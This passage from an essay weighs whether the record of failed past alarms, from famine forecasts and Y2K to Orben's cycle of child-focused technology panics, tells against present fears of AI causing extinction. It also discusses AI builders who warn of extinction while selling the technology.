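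Another problem is that survivors never observe an extinction. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each develop five dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction, about 590 worlds survive all five. If the chance is 0.1%, about 995 survive. Either way, historians in every surviving world look back on five false alarms, and they can't tell from that record alone whether the risk was 10% or 0.1%. Philosophers disagree about whether the historians should treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low, but even if they should, it favours the lower risk by less than two to one.

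This objection applies only to forecasts of extinction. If bombers had destroyed European civilisation, or if famine had killed a billion people in the 1970s, many survivors would have recorded it. Those forecasts did fail. Near misses also leave records, so historians can learn something about the risk of nuclear war from events such as the Cuban missile crisis.

Some dangers may have failed to arrive because people were afraid of them. Landau-Taylor lists smog, polluted rivers and acid rain among the problems that industry was able to solve. He adds that most wealthy countries passed laws requiring the solutions. They would have been much less likely to do so if nobody had been worried. Y2K shows how hard it can be to tell an averted danger from an imaginary one, even though researchers could compare countries that made the repairs with countries, such as Italy, that did little. No such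 comparison would be possible for a danger that affected the whole world at once.

Finally, the earlier alarms were about very different things. A failed forecast about grain harvests is almost no evidence of whether engineers can control a machine more capable than they are. It does suggest that people find stories of ruin easy to believe and pass on. The record of past alarms is therefore a good reason to distrust an alarm supported only by its popularity, but a much weaker reason to dismiss one supported by a detailed argument.

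### Technology panics and warnings from the makers

The psychologist Amy Orben's 2020 article *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* describes a different pattern, involving milder fears that were mostly about children. In 1941, for example, an American doctor reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar worries followed about television, video games and social media.

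In Orben's cycle, a new technology spreads and people start to worry about it. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists begin almost from nothing, because they have no good general theory of how technologies affect people, and their work is too slow to guide policy. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

The cycle fits fears about children and chatbots well. It also offers another reason why a fear can fade without anyone settling whether it was justified. But it doesn't involve a broken promise, since parents worried about radio while it was working as its makers intended. It doesn't explain why people would expect extinction either. None of the panics Orben describes involved that expectation, which suggests that fear of AI has at least one element that earlier panics lacked.

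One possible explanation is that the people who build AI warn about it themselves, but people who worked with earlier technologies also voiced concern. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has used its Doomsday Clock to warn of catastrophe since 1947. Programmers were among those most worried about Y2K, and Baldwin cited the regrets of airmen.

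The people warning about AI are also selling it to the public, which does seem new. The atomic scientists had worked for a government and had no product to sell when they founded the *Bulletin*. Strauss promised cheap power and long life without warning that his reactors might kill everyone. Altman and Amodei have promised abundance and cures while warning of extinction, and they are still building the technology. Landau-Taylor even thinks Yudkowsky's predictions of superintelligence helped inspire Altman, Amodei and Musk to start their companies, which would mean the fear came before the promises that are supposed to have caused it.
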